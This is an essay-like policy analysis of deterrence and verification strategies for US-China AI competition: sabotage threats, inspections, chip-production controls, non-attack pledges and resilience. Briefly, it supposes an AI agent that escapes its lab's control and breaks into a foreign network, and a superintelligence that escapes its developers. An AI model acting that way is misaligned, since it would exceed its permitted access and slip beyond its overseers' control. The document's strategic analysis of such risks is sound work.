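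Suppose the government threatens minor sabotage unless it can inspect the suspected site. If the inspection would detect a real project 90% of the time and falsely flag a harmless site 5% of the time, a clean result would lower the estimated chance of a real project from 17% to about 2%, while a bad result would raise it to 79%. A little espionage would have led to much better knowledge and, in most cases, a peaceful outcome.

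I think this answers the charge of circularity for sites that an agency already suspects, but it is less convincing as a general defence of MAIM. The suspected state may prefer some minor sabotage to an inspection that exposes its best models, so threatening minor sabotage may not be enough to make it accept one. And a government cannot demand to inspect a site it doesn't know about, so the argument is still circular for projects that espionage has missed entirely.

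### Leaving some weaknesses open

A state could also reassure its rival by keeping its AI infrastructure easy to attack. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists deliberately vulnerable American AI infrastructure as one option for reassuring China, citing the MAIM paper as the source. If Beijing is confident that it could stop an American project later, it has less reason to attack before it knows whether the project is dangerous.

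Mueller argues that making American AI infrastructure vulnerable enough would be physically hard, because it is very large and has many duplicate parts. Private companies own most of it and would have to agree. He also points out that a state cannot make itself both as well protected and as vulnerable as possible, so it has to choose whether to discourage an attack by strength or by reassurance.

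The risk of theft depends on which weakness the state leaves open. Building a data centre above ground, far from any city, leaves it open to missiles, but missiles cannot copy its files. A weakness in the computers is much more dangerous. Suppose it lets China disable a training run in a crisis but also gives Chinese hackers a 20% chance each year of copying the model's weights. Over three years, the chance of theft is about 49%. Criminals and other governments could find the same weakness, and they would not have promised to use it only against a recursion.

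One compromise is to protect the model weights heavily but leave the power and cooling exposed. This would preserve the threat of sabotage while reducing the risk of theft. But the defences around the weights would also keep out spies who could tell a rival how far the project has got. The rival could still attack, but would find it harder to judge whether it should. Exposed data centres also wouldn't reassure a rival that suspects the real project is somewhere else.

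### What talks can add

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI at the highest level. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a statement the next day, Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November.

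Mueller had recommended such a dialogue a year earlier. He hoped that work on shared risks would make the status quo a little more acceptable to both sides, but did not expect it to end their rivalry.

An incident channel could be useful when something visible has gone wrong. If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese network, Washington could explain, before Beijing concluded that this was an attack, that it had lost control of the agent. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a state that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Regular talks might help the two sides agree on what a red line means. Neither arrangement gives inspectors access to a building, and a government running a secret project would not use the channel to report it. At most, the channel and the talks could prepare the way for declarations and inspections.

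### A red line at the chip factory

Abecassis prefers earlier red lines, at chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres. These would let a state respond to something physical well before a recursion. Distributed training has made concentration a weaker sign, so production is the more promising point of control.

Very few companies can make these chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips require. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to an approved data centre, and states could stop production at any factory whose owner refused to take part.

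Focusing on chip factories requires much less knowledge of a rival's research. An observer needs to know which factories can make advanced chips, how many chips they make and where those chips go, but not what the models can do, how much of the research is automated or what the developers intend. If secret factories became able to make dangerous chips, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the factories would still be easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

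Existing chips are the main gap. If production were controlled, states would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But nobody could be sure that the search had found them all, and better algorithms would make the missed chips more powerful each year. Scher therefore argues that a lasting halt would need limits on AI research as well as on chips, which brings back much of the difficulty of seeing inside laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis, although volunteers have used such chips to train a model.

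A major drawback of limiting chips is that it would slow medicine, business software and everything else that uses AI. MAIM, by contrast, allows ordinary AI development to continue up to the recursion. MIRI's essay accepts a delay in some of AI's benefits in exchange for a line that outsiders can monitor.

The politics would also be difficult. The most important factories are in Taiwan, so a Chinese threat to enforce the line there would look like part of the dispute over the island, whatever its purpose. China would probably also object that most of the suppliers are in the United States or countries friendly to it. The United States already knows a lot about these companies, so it would gain most from access to Chinese chipmakers. China, meanwhile, would be helping to enforce a system that the United States could more easily turn into an export ban. An agreement would have to offer China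 something in return, perhaps a guaranteed supply of chips for civilian use.

### Promising not to attack

Mazarr would give up the threat of sabotage. Under his plan, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They could also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each side would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and would protect its society against cyberattacks and other harm.

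The plan reduces the danger of a false alarm. A government that wrongly believes its rival has begun a recursion would respond by spending more on its own AI and defences. That could waste a lot of money, but it would not start a war. Missing a project would also matter less if superintelligence arrives in many small steps, as Mazarr expects, because the government would have time to notice that it was falling behind in some areas and catch up.

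Even so, he wants the "maximum possible knowledge" of AI programmes in China and elsewhere. He thinks intelligence on AI will eventually matter more than intelligence on rival armed forces. On his account, states would have to know which areas of AI are advancing fastest, whether anyone is losing control of a system, and who was responsible for an attack.

The last of these can come largely from a state's own data centres. After a training run fails, engineers have to find out whether the cause was a fault, a criminal or a foreign government. This should be easier than learning what a rival is doing in secret, because they can examine every machine. But a promise of restraint would be harder to keep once they first found a rival's software in their systems.

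His advice to hide and disperse American AI infrastructure works against this aim. If China did the same, each side could learn less about the other, and perhaps not much at all. His plan can tolerate this better than MAIM can, because it doesn't depend on attacking hidden laboratories, but it would still fail if a secret recursion produced a decisive lead within months.

### Preparing to ride it out

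The AGI Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller requires even less cooperation. The United States would make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. The priority is to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to leave American leaders as many choices as possible. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow anyone down.

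Resilience requires little knowledge of any particular rival. A spare power supply helps against a Chinese missile, a Russian cyberattack or an ordinary storm, even if the owner doesn't know in advance which will come. Mueller notes elsewhere that many such measures threaten nobody, but that they make companies less efficient and that private owners may resist paying for them unless they are convinced of the danger.

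Countering new weapons requires more knowledge of a rival, because engineers can't design a defence against an AI-run cyberattack without some idea of what the attack could do. The United States would have to learn about a rival's military systems early enough to respond. It could learn some of this from tests, exercises and smaller conflicts, without seeing the laboratory where the research took place. That makes the strategy less sensitive to hidden projects than MAIM is, as long as a new capability passes through those stages before a rival uses it in a major attack. A superintelligence that went directly from a secret laboratory to a decisive attack would give no such warning, and neither would one that escaped its developers. Having several independent power grids and communication networks might limit the damage in either case, but nobody knows by how much.
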